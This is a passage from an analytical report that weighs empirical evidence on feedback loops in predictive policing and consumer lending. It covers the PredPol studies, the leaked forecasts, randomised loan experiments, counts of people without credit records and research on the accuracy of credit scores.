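Police records cannot show whether predictive patrols reduce crime, because patrols lower recorded crime by deterring offences and raise it by discovering them, and the two effects can cancel out. Researchers would instead need to survey residents regularly about the crimes they had experienced and where those happened. Drug offences have no victim to survey, so researchers would need a health survey like the one Lum and Isaac used for Oakland. Mohler and colleagues suggest tracking police cars by GPS, which would show where officers actually went.

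The main outcome would be the gap between each neighbourhood's share of patrol time and its share of crime as measured by surveys. A runaway loop would widen that gap in districts where the system learned from crimes discovered by the patrols it directed, but not in the other districts. If the old records were biased and those discoveries sustained the bias, the gap would persist in the first group of districts and shrink in the second.

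Such a trial would have to be large. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, tested four changes to the Philadelphia design on paper and found that only larger patrol areas gave an acceptable chance of detecting an effect. Larger areas would also make the survey feasible. If 13 percent of residents had been victims of crime, measuring that rate to within two percentage points would take about 1,100 interviews per district. Twenty districts would need 22,000 interviews per survey round, about twice as many as in the Bogotá survey. Even then, the trial could detect patrols drifting between neighbourhoods but not between blocks.

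## Studies of predictive policing in use

A change of settings at one American police department allowed Jabri to estimate how the records from a map square change when PredPol puts that square on officers' maps. This estimate partly made up for the lack of a long trial. Any feedback loop starts with such a change in the records, and the simulations used a guess for its size.

### How a change of settings created a comparison

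The department, which Jabri promised not to name, serves more than a million people. Until 20 November 2019, its day-shift forecasts used burglaries from vehicles, vehicle thefts, robberies, assaults and calls about gunshots. On that date it added burglaries of homes and businesses. The new boxes had the same name as the old ones, so officers had little reason to notice a difference. The official in charge told Jabri that the change came about randomly.

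PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background after officers stopped receiving them, so Jabri could see which squares the map would have shown under the old settings. Suppose square A has many car thefts and square B has many house burglaries. After the change, B replaces A on the map, although the old formula still ranks A in the district's top 24. Square A can then serve in a comparison group because it is a high-risk place without directed patrols.

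Jabri compares recorded crime in the old formula's boxes before and after officers stopped receiving them. Some squares qualified under both formulas and stayed on the map, so the calculation accounts for them separately. It also adjusts for each square's usual level of crime, district-wide changes on the same day, and the square's crime over the previous seven day shifts and twelve months. The data cover 8,224 squares from 20 May 2019 to the end of February 2020.

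The table gives the results per 1,000 boxes per day shift. The ranges are 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| What police recorded | Average in PredPol boxes | Estimated effect of being on the map | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | 9.3 | −2.9 | −5.8 to 0.0 |
| Calls about gunshots | 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 to +1.1 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 to +1.6 |

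A fall of 2.9 is about 30 percent of the average. For one district's 24 boxes, that means one fewer serious crime every two weeks, though the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to twice that. Crime did not seem to move to the surrounding squares. When Jabri included the eight squares around each box, the fall was larger, at 4.8 crimes per 1,000.

### How far to trust the estimates

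Jabri had no data on where officers went, so the estimates measure the effect of marking a square on the map, whether or not anyone patrolled it. Jabri takes the rise in gunshot calls as a sign that officers did go to the marked squares, because they may have heard shots themselves or made residents more willing to call. But the estimated rise is larger than the average number of calls, so its exact size deserves little weight.

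Seasonal change is a bigger problem, because the old boxes were on the map in summer and autumn and off it in winter. Jabri's adjustment for district-wide changes subtracts the same number of incidents from every square, but when incidents fall by the same percentage everywhere, busy squares lose more than quiet ones. If traffic incidents dropped by a quarter everywhere in winter, the drop would be 0.4 per 1,000 in PredPol boxes and 0.1 in the average square. The difference of 0.3, about two-fifths of the estimated rise, would look like an effect of patrols. The adjustment for recent crime may remove some of this difference. For serious crime, a winter lull would instead hide some of the deterrence.

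Jabri's data on box locations go back to March 2018, so the same calculation could be repeated for the previous winter. Officers received the old boxes throughout that winter, so the calculation should show no effect. If it did show one, seasonal changes would be the likely cause. The 2023 draft does not include this test.

Jabri's second method compares squares that just made the top 24 with squares that just missed. It gives a larger fall in serious crime, of 5.0 per 1,000 boxes. Jabri did not have PredPol's scores and used a neural network to estimate them from past crimes. The network classified 92 percent of cases correctly, and the analysis dropped the rest. The margin of error does not include the uncertainty in the estimated scores, so the agreement between the two methods is weaker support than it looks.

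### Why racial disparities in arrests grew

Jabri also tests whether the map changed arrests of Black and white people by the same proportion. The proportions apparently differed for serious violent crime.

| Arrests for assault and robbery, per 1,000 boxes | Estimated number off the map | Change when on the map |
|---|---|---|
| White people, in the box | 0.41 | −0.34 (−82%) |
| Black people, in the box | 0.99 | −0.08 (−8%) |
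| White people, box and surrounding squares | 0.94 | −0.64 (−68%) |
| Black people, box and surrounding squares | 1.95 | +0.47 (+24%) |

The disparity grew because arrests of white people fell. Neither change for Black people is distinguishable from zero. In traffic incidents, arrests of Black people seemed to rise, while arrests of white people did not clearly change. Jabri sees this as a sign of unequal enforcement, because officers have more discretion over traffic stops. For burglary and vehicle theft, arrests of both groups seemed to fall, and the proportions did not differ significantly.

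These results rest on very few arrests. The estimates imply that police made about 0.08 arrests of white people for serious violent crime per 1,000 boxes on the map. A district had 24 boxes on each of the 184 day shifts before the change, or 4,416 in total, so the rate amounts to about one arrest for every three districts in six months. A few more arrests could have removed the disparity. Jabri makes four comparisons between Black and white arrests, with p-values of 0.019, 0.047, 0.085 and 0.64. None is below 0.0125, the threshold under a standard correction for four tests. The growth in disparities is therefore much less certain than the draft's abstract suggests, though it is a reason to study other cities.

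### Which crimes make the loop feed itself

Because deterrence removes records and discovery adds them, a loop can damp itself or feed itself, depending on which crime types the forecast uses. Adding up Jabri's estimates shows how that would work in this department:

| Records used by the forecast | Change per 1,000 boxes on the map |
|---|---|
| Serious crimes and gunshot calls | −2.3 |
| Serious crimes, gunshot calls and traffic incidents | −1.6 |
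| Gunshot calls and traffic incidents only | +1.4 |

The top row is close to what the department used, so its feedback loop probably damped itself, although the margin of error includes zero. Including traffic incidents would have weakened the damping without reversing it. A department that forecast only traffic incidents and gunshots would have had a loop that reinforced itself.

Either loop would have been slow. A square on the map for every day shift of a year would lose about 0.9 records with the inputs in the top row, or gain about 0.5 with those in the bottom row. Few squares were on the map nearly that often. Of the 1,924 squares that the old formula listed during the study, it listed nearly half on five or fewer of the 286 day shifts, and only about 120 on more than 100. A runaway loop would need a stable group of squares like those 120.

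The rise in traffic incidents is about 47 percent of the average, compared with the 20 percent that Lum and Isaac assumed for drug crime in Oakland. Their figure may have been too low for offences that officers discover, but the 47 percent estimate is too uncertain to settle this because its range includes zero.

Some gunshot calls come from residents, so a department would class them as reported incidents, yet they appear to increase when patrols are near. The usual advice to leave out discovered incidents doesn't account for this increase if incidents are classified only by who reported them.

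Damping also corrects least where old records most exaggerated crime. A square that is on the map because of such records has little serious crime for patrols to deter, so they cannot lower its count by much, but officers can still find traffic or drug offences there.

### The leaked PredPol predictions

Jabri studied one department, while The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reports a joint investigation with Gizmodo that covered 38. Its data, the largest collection of real forecasts, came to light by accident when Gizmodo found PredPol's files on an unsecured cloud server. The files held 7.8 million predictions for 70 clients, including one that used the software to forecast oil theft in Venezuela and another that used it to forecast protests in Bahrain. The Markup kept only US police and sheriff's departments with at least six months of data, which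 left 5.9 million predictions from February 2018 to January 2021.

The reporters matched each prediction to a census block group, an area with about 1,600 residents on average. In each jurisdiction they compared the most-targeted and least-targeted 5 percent of block groups with the jurisdiction as a whole. To allow for errors in the census estimates, they used the lowest of three values for each count.

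| Group | Jurisdictions where the group's share was above average in the most-targeted areas | Jurisdictions where it was above average in the least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Latino residents | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White residents | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |

The pattern is clearest for white residents. Latino residents were over-represented in the most-targeted areas of only slightly more than half of the jurisdictions. The Markup's headline figure, that Black or Latino residents were over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 32 jurisdictions, looks stronger partly because it combines the two groups.

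PredPol's predictions correlated about as strongly with poverty as with race. The typical correlation between predictions and the share of low-income households was 0.27, compared with −0.26 for the share of white residents and 0.16 for the share of Black residents. The analysis does not separate the effects of race and income. In 27 jurisdictions, households earning under $45,000 made up a larger share of the most-targeted areas than of the whole jurisdiction. In 22 jurisdictions, more than three-quarters of public housing sites were in areas that PredPol targeted more than the median.

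Block groups are much larger than PredPol's squares, so the reporters also looked at individual blocks in 135 block groups whose populations had changed little since 2010. In about two-thirds of these, the most-targeted block had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the typical block around it. But ten jurisdictions did not follow the general pattern. In some of them, many predictions fell on shopping-centre car parks or main roads in white, wealthier areas.

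The Markup had no independent measure of crime, so it could not tell how much of the pattern reflected real differences in victimisation. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, argued that areas got more boxes because their residents reported more crime. This is plausible for burglary, but the Bogotá survey shows how much reported crime can differ from actual crime.

MacDonald also called the data erroneous and incomplete. He said the files for at least 20 departments included reports that the company had generated for its own tests after the customer left. The Markup had already removed predictions dated outside the period when each department used the software. MacDonald also said that Jacksonville, Texas, had doubled up some shifts by mistake and so received extra predictions. The Markup kept these because the department had received them.

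Some customers ignored the company's advice to leave out drug crimes. Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 predictions for drug offences and many more for traffic offences and drunk driving. Officers discover most such offences themselves, so they could have created a feedback loop if they followed the predictions. Piscataway's police chief told The Markup he had considered the software useless when he took over.

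### Did the predictions change arrests?

The Markup sent more than 100 records requests to police departments, and 11 supplied arrest data. In places that PredPol flagged at some point, arrest rates were the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. The Markup found neither the fall in arrests that PredPol had said its patrols would bring by deterring crime, nor the rise in arrests for some offences that the feedback argument suggests.

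The most likely reason is that many officers did not follow the predictions. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers responded to fewer than 2 percent of them, according to the department's own logs, which may be incomplete. The police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they had never passed the predictions on to individual officers. Because a prediction cannot start a feedback loop unless someone acts on it, these departments provide little evidence of what would happen where officers did follow the predictions.

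All 11 departments made more arrests per resident in the most-targeted areas than in the jurisdiction as a whole. This could mean that the areas had more crime, that police had long concentrated on them, or both. Forecasts and arrests diverged widely at one housing complex in Jacksonville, where PredPol predicted an assault 3,276 times in 614 days, partly because of the extra shifts. Police made 31 arrests there. Four were for assault or domestic violence, and most of the others were for outstanding warrants or drug possession. The drug arrests would not have been used to forecast assaults, so they could not have caused the patrols to return.

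The leaked files could support a more direct test, because for some departments they cover almost three years, long enough to see whether predictions became more concentrated in the same squares. The Markup added up each area's predictions over the whole period, which hides any such trend. Even if the trend were clear, researchers would still have to compare it with a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols, since crime itself may have become more concentrated.

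### Arrests before and after PredPol in Los Angeles

William Isaac, Lum's co-author on the Oakland study, compared monthly arrest rates before and after the three Los Angeles trial divisions began using PredPol. He grouped neighbourhoods by how much crime police had recorded there beforehand. The table shows the change in arrests per resident in the quarter of neighbourhoods with the most recorded crime.

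| Division | Black residents | Latino residents | White residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | +47.5% | +25% | +48.4% |
| North Hollywood | +55.5% | +44.1% | +36.9% |
| Southwest | +38% | +45% | Fell |

Isaac concludes that PredPol seems to have amplified existing arrest patterns, especially for Black residents, whose arrest rates were already higher. The figures do not establish this, because he did not compare these divisions with others that lacked the software. Any citywide change in police tactics would therefore look like an effect of PredPol. In Foothill, the arrest rate also rose by as large a percentage for white residents as for Black residents.

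Isaac's numbers also have problems. He ends the earlier period for Foothill in October 2010, but according to CrimeSolutions the trial there began on 7 November 2011. Unless the date is a misprint, PredPol was not in use there during the first year of the "after" period. He also gives the same averages for Black arrests in Foothill and North Hollywood, 427 per 100,000 residents before and 644 after. That is a rise of 51 percent, which matches neither figure in the table.

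His breakdown of arrests by offence is more useful. During the Foothill trial, offences such as drug possession and loitering made up 41 percent of arrests, and property crime 11 percent. PredPol's Los Angeles forecasts used only burglary and vehicle crime, so most arrests could not feed back into the forecasts directly, even if the patrols had caused them. More arrests in a neighbourhood would still harm the people arrested, and could influence commanders who plan other patrols.

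### What police use in 2026

Of the 13 police departments that answered The Markup's questions in 2021, 11 had stopped using PredPol. Forecasting has continued, however, and proceedings of a workshop at the US National Academies describe predictive analytics as commonly embedded in everyday policing systems. This makes feedback harder to study, because a general crime-mapping or dispatch system may not store its forecasts as a separate list of boxes like the one Jabri used. Butt (2026) writes that police in Canada still use predictive tools without formal government audits of their effect on racial discrimination.

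Some newer systems flag people instead of places. An Associated Press investigation, published in PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025), found that the US Border Patrol monitors millions of drivers nationwide. Cameras record number plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles whose starting point, destination or route looks suspicious. If federal agents alert local police, the police may stop the driver for something like speeding or failing to signal. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports that the agency hid some of its cameras in ordinary traffic equipment and also used plate data from other police forces and private companies.

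The flags now cover more than driving. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) cites a September 2026 report by 404 Media that government "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams" pick people for stops and searches based on patterns in their finances. EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* explains that these teams belong to the border agency and hide their role behind local police.

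A programme like this has the same selective-labels problem as a lender. Suppose police search 100 flagged cars and find drugs in five. To tell whether flagging helped, they need to know how often they would have found drugs in similar cars that the algorithm did not flag. If the system learned only from the five successful searches, it would also repeat the error in the urn model of counting discoveries without dividing by visits.

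Outsiders cannot tell whether the Border Patrol's system learns in this way. The ACLU of Maine notes that little is known about which movements the agency considers suspicious. Records of the stops reveal little either, because the stated reason may be speeding or a tinted window. According to Laperruque, the real reasons for stops have become public only through drivers' own inquiries and court cases. The stops explained this way are a poor sample, because a driver who is let go with a warning has little reason to investigate.

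The disguised stops could also distort other forecasts. If local police record one as an ordinary traffic offence, a place-based system that uses traffic records will count it as evidence about that stretch of road. An analyst would need to know which stops began with a federal flag to remove them.

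## Randomised experiments in lending

The lending loop supposedly starts when a refusal leaves an applicant without a credit record. Comparing approved applicants with refused ones cannot test this, because lenders refuse people for reasons that also affect their later records. In 2004 a South African lender avoided this problem by having a computer randomly choose which borderline refusals its staff should reverse. Karlan and Zinman (2008) designed the experiment with the lender and report its results in *Expanding Credit Access*.

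### A second look at 787 refusals

The lender made small cash loans to working people who usually could not borrow from banks. Nearly every first-time borrower got a four-month loan at 11.75 percent a month, charged on the original amount throughout. Someone who borrowed 1,000 rand repaid 1,470 rand in four equal instalments, an annual rate of about 200 percent. The median loan in the experiment was $127, or 40 percent of the median borrower's gross monthly income.

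Over two months, about 3,000 new customers applied at eight branches around Cape Town, Port Elizabeth and Durban. Loan officers approved 1,405 of them as usual and ruled out another 705 for reasons such as suspected fraud or very heavy debts, which left 787 marginal refusals. For each of these, software randomly generated a message to the officer either to approve the loan or to keep refusing it. The chance of an approval message was one in two for applicants with better credit scores and one in four for the rest. Officers received approval messages for 325 applicants and refusal messages for the other 462, and none of the applicants knew that chance had played a part.

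Staff made the loan in only 172 of the 325 cases, or 53 percent. Branch managers' pay depended partly on how loans performed, so they could lose money by approving a bad loan but not by turning away a good customer.

Staff did not choose at random which messages to follow, so Karlan and Zinman compare all applicants who got an approval message with all who did not, whether or not they received a loan. Only seven people in the second group got a loan from this lender. The effect of getting a loan is therefore about twice the effect of the message, at least for applicants whom staff were willing to approve.

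### Effects on credit records

South African credit bureaus, like American ones, do not give ordinary scores to people with thin files. Karlan and Zinman obtained bureau data on all 787 applicants at the end of 2005 and of 2006. The ranges below are 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Time since application | Effect of the message on the share with a score | Effect on the score itself |
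|---|---|---|
| 13–15 months | +6.7 percentage points (2.2 to 11.2) | +1.5 points (−7.5 to 10.4) |
| 25–27 months | +5.9 percentage points (1.6 to 10.2) | +0.7 points (−8.7 to 10.0) |

These figures imply that after about a year, roughly 16 percent of the applicants who stayed refused had no score, against 9 percent of those with an approval message. Refusal kept some applicants' credit files too thin to score, and the gap had hardly narrowed a year later. But about five in six of the refused applicants had a score, so lock-in of this kind affected only a minority of them.

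This study tests the claim more directly than any other. The two groups differed only by chance and by the message, so any difference in their records larger than chance would produce must be due to the message. The bureau data also do not depend on what applicants remember or admit, which matters because, in a follow-up survey, half of the people known to have borrowed from the lender in the previous year reported no borrowing at all.

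The flat average score is about what the simulation by Liu and colleagues would predict, in which repaying a loan adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150. By May 2005, 71.5 percent of the 172 new borrowers had repaid in full. If all the others counted as defaults, the average loan would raise a score by 11 points and the average approval message by about 6, too little for this experiment to detect. Many borrowers' scores could have risen while others fell sharply.

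### Gains, stress and profit

An independent firm that did not know about the experiment surveyed 626 of the applicants' households six to twelve months after the application. All the applicants had jobs when they applied. When surveyed, those with an approval message were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job, and their households were 6 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. Their households also seemed to earn more and to be above the poverty line more often, though the evidence for those results is weaker (p = 0.06 and 0.07). Karlan and Zinman suggest that the loans helped people keep their jobs by covering emergencies such as a car repair. Transport was the second most common use of borrowed money, after paying other debts.

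Stress was about 8 percent higher in the group with approval messages. This estimate is uncertain (p = 0.11), partly because a software fault meant that only about 250 people answered the questions. It is also unclear who was affected. Karlan and Zinman find that a combined measure of stress and depression worsened significantly among women but not men. According to J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa*, a companion study found more stress but fewer symptoms of depression in men, and no significant effect in women. Neither pattern deserves much confidence, because the sample included only about 125 people of each sex.

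The lender agreed to the experiment because its senior managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. The profits suggest the managers were right. The table compares the 172 loans that staff first refused with the 1,405 they approved as usual.

| | First refused, then approved | Approved as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid in full by May 2005 | 71.5% | 76.4% |
| Profit per loan, after staff costs | 201 rand ($32) | 284 rand ($45) |
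| Profit per loan, low credit scores | 197 rand | 147 rand |
| Profit per loan, high credit scores | 206 rand | 321 rand |

The extra loans made money, though probably less than ordinary ones. Among applicants with low scores, the loans that staff had first refused did at least as well as those they had approved, so staff judgement added little for these applicants.

The high interest explains much of the result. At 470 rand of interest on a loan of 1,000, a lender breaks even if 68 percent of borrowers repay in full and the others pay nothing. In practice, many of the borrowers who did not repay in full still paid something. At an ordinary bank's interest rates, lending to a group in which 28 percent failed to repay in full would almost certainly lose money, and refusing them would not be a mistake.

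### What one lender cannot show

The experiment tested whether refusal leaves applicants without a score, but not whether lacking a score leads to further refusals. In the lender's data, applicants with a score were 19 percent more likely to be approved than those without one who had the same internal score at the same branch in the same month. Scores were not randomly assigned in this comparison, so people who had them may have differed in other ways that the lender could see. A bank holding company absorbed the lender in 2005, before the lender could apply the results, so nobody learned whether the new repayment records would have changed its decisions.

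The results also apply only to people near the lender's cut-off. They leave out the 705 hopeless cases, the applicants whom staff refused in spite of the message, and anyone who never applied because they expected a refusal. The last group may include many of the people with no credit file. Two years is also a short period for judging whether people are shut out of credit permanently.

The gains to borrowers may not carry over to other places. In *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2010) report a similar experiment with small-business owners in Manila. The results did not support the usual claim that such credit raises profits, business size and household consumption.

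### Credit-builder loans in St. Louis

Some American lenders sell credit-builder loans, which are meant to add to a thin credit file without any risk to the lender, because the borrower pays before receiving the money. St. Louis Community Credit Union put $600 in a locked account and released $50 after each of the borrower's twelve monthly payments of about $54. The loan cost the borrower $48, and the credit bureaus received a report each month on what looked like an ordinary instalment loan.

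Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022), in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, tested the loan on 1,531 members who had said they were interested in it. Half could open the loan immediately, while the other half were told they first had to take an online personal finance course that lasted just under an hour. Staff often waived the course and only two people finished it, but the expectation of having to take it deterred many. Within 18 months, 12 percent of this group had opened a loan, compared with 30 percent of the first group.

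On average the offer made no clear difference. It raised the share of people with a score by an estimated 1.8 percentage points and lowered the average score by 1.9 points, both well within the margin of error. A search through many borrower characteristics then found that the effect depended heavily on how many instalment loans people already had and how often they had recently applied for credit.

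| Effect of the offer on credit score | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Third of members with least instalment borrowing | +15 | +13 |
| Third of members with most instalment borrowing | −17 | −15 |

The offer persuaded only about 18 in 100 people to open a loan, so the effect on those who did would be about five times larger. After 18 months, Burke and colleagues found no evidence that the effect still varied between members, so the gains and losses may have been temporary.

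Scores fell because people who already had instalment loans began to miss payments on them. The extra $54 a month could be hard to meet even though $50 of it came straight back, because nearly two-thirds of the members had less than $54 in their credit union accounts when they joined the study. About four in ten borrowers were also at least 30 days late on the credit-builder loan itself. A late payment stays on an American credit report for seven years, so a loan meant to improve a thin credit file can make it worse.

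The evidence on who gained a score is less certain. The CFPB's *Targeting credit builder loans* (2020), a summary by the US regulator that paid for the trial, reports a 24 percent increase in the likelihood of having a score among people without existing loans. That figure comes from an earlier version of the study, and the evidence in the published paper is weaker. Of the members who had no score at the start, 47 percent of those with immediate access had one 18 months later, against 49 percent of those told to take the course. The groups had only 137 and 108 people, so the comparison could miss a real gain of ten percentage points. Some of the CFPB's increase may also come from people who had a score and would otherwise have lost it.

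About half of the members without a score acquired one within a year and a half, most of them without a credit-builder loan. This matters for the lock-in argument whether or not the loan works. However, these members belonged to a credit union and wanted to build credit, so other people may find it harder to get a score.

The trial also shows that comparing people who take such a loan with people who decline it can easily overstate its benefit. The scores of people who opened the loan rose by 11 points relative to those of people who declined the same offer. Since the offer had no average effect, Burke and colleagues conclude that the loan attracted people whose credit was already improving. Opening the loan could therefore be a useful signal to other lenders, but they cannot see it because the bureaus list the loan as an ordinary instalment loan.

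### Does a high interest rate cause default?

A lender's interest rates can also feed back into its data, because high rates can cause some of the defaults they were meant to cover. Separating this effect from ordinary risk requires comparing similar borrowers who pay different rates.

*Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman 2008) describes an experiment that a South African lender ran in 2003. The lender wrote to about 58,000 former customers with good repayment histories and offered each a randomly chosen interest rate, from 3.25 percent a month up to the customer's usual rate. After approving a loan, it unexpectedly gave some borrowers a lower rate than the letter had offered. Borrowers who had accepted the same offer could then have different rates, and any difference in default between them came from the rate itself. Comparing borrowers who had accepted different offers but ended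 up with the same rate showed whether expensive loans attract riskier borrowers. The lender also promised about half of the borrowers that they would keep their rate on future loans if they stayed in good standing.

Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence that the terms of a loan affect repayment, and weaker evidence that high rates attract riskier borrowers. They roughly estimate that borrowers' response to these incentives explains 13 to 21 percent of default, or two to three of the about 15 defaults that were normal per 100 loans to repeat customers. The estimate reflects the promise of cheap future loans as well as the current rate, so it does not isolate the effect of a high rate on default.

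Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, studied an experiment in Mexico on 144,000 holders of a credit card aimed at people with little or no credit history. The bank randomly assigned each cardholder an annual interest rate of 15, 25, 35 or 45 percent, which applied from March 2007 to May 2009. About 19 percent of cardholders defaulted over the 26 months, and cutting the rate from 45 to 15 percent lowered default by 2.5 percentage points. Mexican central bank regulators had predicted a fall of 8.6 points.

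So the loop exists, but a rough calculation suggests that it soon becomes negligible. If the bank raises its rate by 30 points, about 1.2 more customers per 100 default each year. If the bank lost the whole balance on each of them, it would need to add about 1.5 points to the rate to cover the losses. That increase would cause about 0.06 more defaults per 100 customers a year, and each further round would be about a twentieth the size of the last. In the earlier example of a bank with two groups of borrowers, adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecast that was ten points higher raised default by two points. Based on the Mexican figures, the same difference in forecast would raise it by about half a point.

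The interest rate had no effect on default among the newest customers, who had held the card for less than a year when the experiment began. They defaulted twice as often as customers of two years or more (36 percent against 18), and the bank had the least information about them because their histories were short. Charging them a high rate does not seem to have caused the defaults that would justify it, at least over 26 months.

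Castellanos and colleagues matched the cardholders to social security records and used mass layoffs to identify people who had lost work through no fault of their own. Job loss raised the chance of default by 7.6 percentage points over the next 18 months, about seven times the effect of the 30-point difference in interest rates over the same period. A credit file records the missed payments without showing that the borrower was laid off.

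The experiment is a limited test of the loop because everyone in it already held the card, so it cannot show who would have applied at each rate. It may also understate how much interest rates affect default on more expensive loans. Castellanos and colleagues estimate that losing 1,000 pesos over 18 months raised default by roughly the same amount whether the cause was interest, a higher minimum payment or a lost job. If default depends on how much cash borrowers lose, interest should raise it more where it takes a larger share of income. On the South African lender's four-month loans, interest took nearly 5 percent of a typical borrower's gross pay.

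## What credit records show

If refusals keep credit files thin and thin files lead to more refusals, many adults should have no credit score, and a runaway loop would make their share grow. In the best-known US estimate, published in 2015, the CFPB found that 25.9 million adults, or 11 percent, had no credit record in December 2010. Kambara and Luce lowered that estimate to 13.5 million in June 2025.

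### The corrected count

The sample behind the 2015 figure left out files that held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the CFPB counted those people as having no file. The CFPB also made a smaller mistake in the other direction by treating files that contained only lenders' inquiries as credit records. Fixing that alone would have raised the estimate to 12 percent.

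| Share of US adults | 2010, as published in 2015 | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| No score: file has no recent activity | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| No score: file has too little information | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| No record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

The correction mostly moved people from one category to another. It raised the number of people with a credit file but no score to 29.7 million, while the total share of adults without a score fell only from 19.3 to 18.5 percent.

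The estimate of how many adults have no record is also sensitive to small errors, because Kambara and Luce calculate it by subtracting the number of credit files from the number of adults. For 2020, they counted about 251 million files and 258 million adults, which left 7.0 million people. They had already removed files that looked like duplicates. If 1 percent of the remaining files were also duplicates, the true figure would be 9.5 million.

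The number of adults without a credit score fell from about 43 million in 2010 to 32 million in 2020, even though the adult population grew by 23 million. This is strong evidence against a runaway loop across the whole population. It is weaker evidence against lock-in because the two counts do not follow individuals, so people without a score in 2010 could still have lacked one in 2020 while younger adults acquired theirs.

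The share of adults without a score could also have risen in one group while it fell nationally. For example, the national totals would match the corrected ones if the share rose from 30 to 40 percent in a group making up a tenth of adults and fell from 17.2 to 9.4 percent among everyone else. Kambara and Luce leave differences between groups to later work. The CFPB (2015) had reported that racial and ethnic differences appeared early in adult life and persisted, but that analysis used the faulty sample.

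Having a score does not guarantee access to credit either. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) puts 63 million of the 226 million adults with scores in the subprime band, which lenders consider the riskiest. Some people who once had no score may now have a low one.

### How people get a first record

People often describe credit invisibility as a "Catch-22", in which nobody can get credit without already having had it. *Becoming Credit Visible* (Brevoort and Kambara, 2017) examined how 1.09 million Americans acquired their first credit record, 77 percent of them before they turned 25. The table shows the most common first items on these records.

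| First item on the file | Low-income neighbourhoods | Upper-income neighbourhoods | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 34% | 44% | 38% |
| Student loan | 13% | 18% | 16% |
| Store card or other retail loan | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| Car loan | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| Debt in collection or other non-loan item | 27% | 8% | 15% |

About 65 percent of these people opened their first account by themselves, with no credit history. So lenders often lend to people without a history, and the Catch-22 is not a general rule. Brevoort and Kambara could not see why the lenders approved them, though they suggest an existing bank account might help. Secured cards, which FICO recommends for building a history, were the first item on the credit record for only 2 percent.

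Another quarter had help from someone else's credit. Some borrowed jointly, while others became authorised users, who can spend on another person's card without being liable for the debt. The card's whole history then appears on the authorised user's file. On average, authorised users under 25 gained more than five years of history this way, without borrowing anything. In upper-income neighbourhoods, 30 percent of people had either kind of help, compared with 15 percent in low-income neighbourhoods.

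People in low-income neighbourhoods were also more than three times as likely to start their credit record with an item that was not a loan. Most of these items were unpaid bills that had gone to a debt collector, often for medical care or a phone. Phone companies and payday lenders usually report nothing while a customer pays, but if the customer stops, the debt can reach the credit bureau and create a file. Brevoort and Kambara estimate that 87 percent of the non-loan first items were of a kind that almost always counts against the borrower. People who start this way are no longer credit invisible, but they may find it harder to get a loan than before.

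The true share who start with an unpaid bill is probably higher, because the study used a sample that Kambara and Luce later found was missing people whose files contained only debts in collection.

Student borrowing may explain some of the increase in adults with scores. Among people under 25, the share whose first record was a student loan rose from about 10 percent in 2006 to more than 26 percent in 2016, according to the CFPB. Some of these borrowers might otherwise have started with a credit card, so the growth may include people who would have had a record anyway.

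Brevoort and Kambara had no data on people who never acquired a credit record, so they can describe how people acquire one but not how many tried and failed.

### How accurate scores are for different applicants

Among people who have credit scores, the scores predict default better for some groups than for others. Blattner and Nelson measured the difference among US mortgage applicants, using TransUnion credit files from 2009 to 2017. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and counted applicants as low-income if the credit bureau's estimate of their income was in the bottom quarter.

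Researchers judged refused mortgage applicants by whether they fell at least 90 days behind on other debts. Among people who did get a mortgage, 42 percent of those who fell that far behind on other debts also fell behind on the mortgage, compared with 4 percent of the rest. Other debts are therefore an informative substitute for mortgage records, but nearly two-thirds of the people who fell behind on their mortgages had not fallen that far behind on other debts.

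Their main measure of accuracy is how often the score ranks an applicant who did not default above one who later did. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Applicants | Pairs ranked correctly | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Non-minority | 86.3% | 13.7% |
| Minority | 80.5% | 19.5% |
| Higher-income | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Low-income | 78.7% | 21.3% |

Blattner and Nelson describe the gaps as 7 and 9 percent lower accuracy. The gaps look larger when measured by mistakes. The score misranked pairs of minority applicants about 40 percent more often than pairs of non-minority applicants, and pairs of low-income applicants about 60 percent more often than pairs with higher incomes.

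To test whether the scoring formula was at fault, they built their own models from up to 219 items in the credit files. The gaps barely changed when they fitted a separate model to each group or when they gave the groups equal weight. They conclude that the problem is in the files and that better prediction technology cannot fix it.

That claim is right about the gap but too pessimistic about accuracy. Their best model correctly ranked 84.0 percent of pairs of minority applicants, while the commercial score correctly ranked 82.9 percent of pairs of non-minority applicants in the same test. Better modelling could therefore make scores as accurate for minority applicants as existing scores are for non-minority applicants, although it would also improve scores for non-minority applicants.

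### How much of the gap comes from thin files

Thin credit files, which list few accounts, make scores less accurate. The score ranked 72 percent of pairs correctly among applicants with one or two accounts and 85 percent among those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

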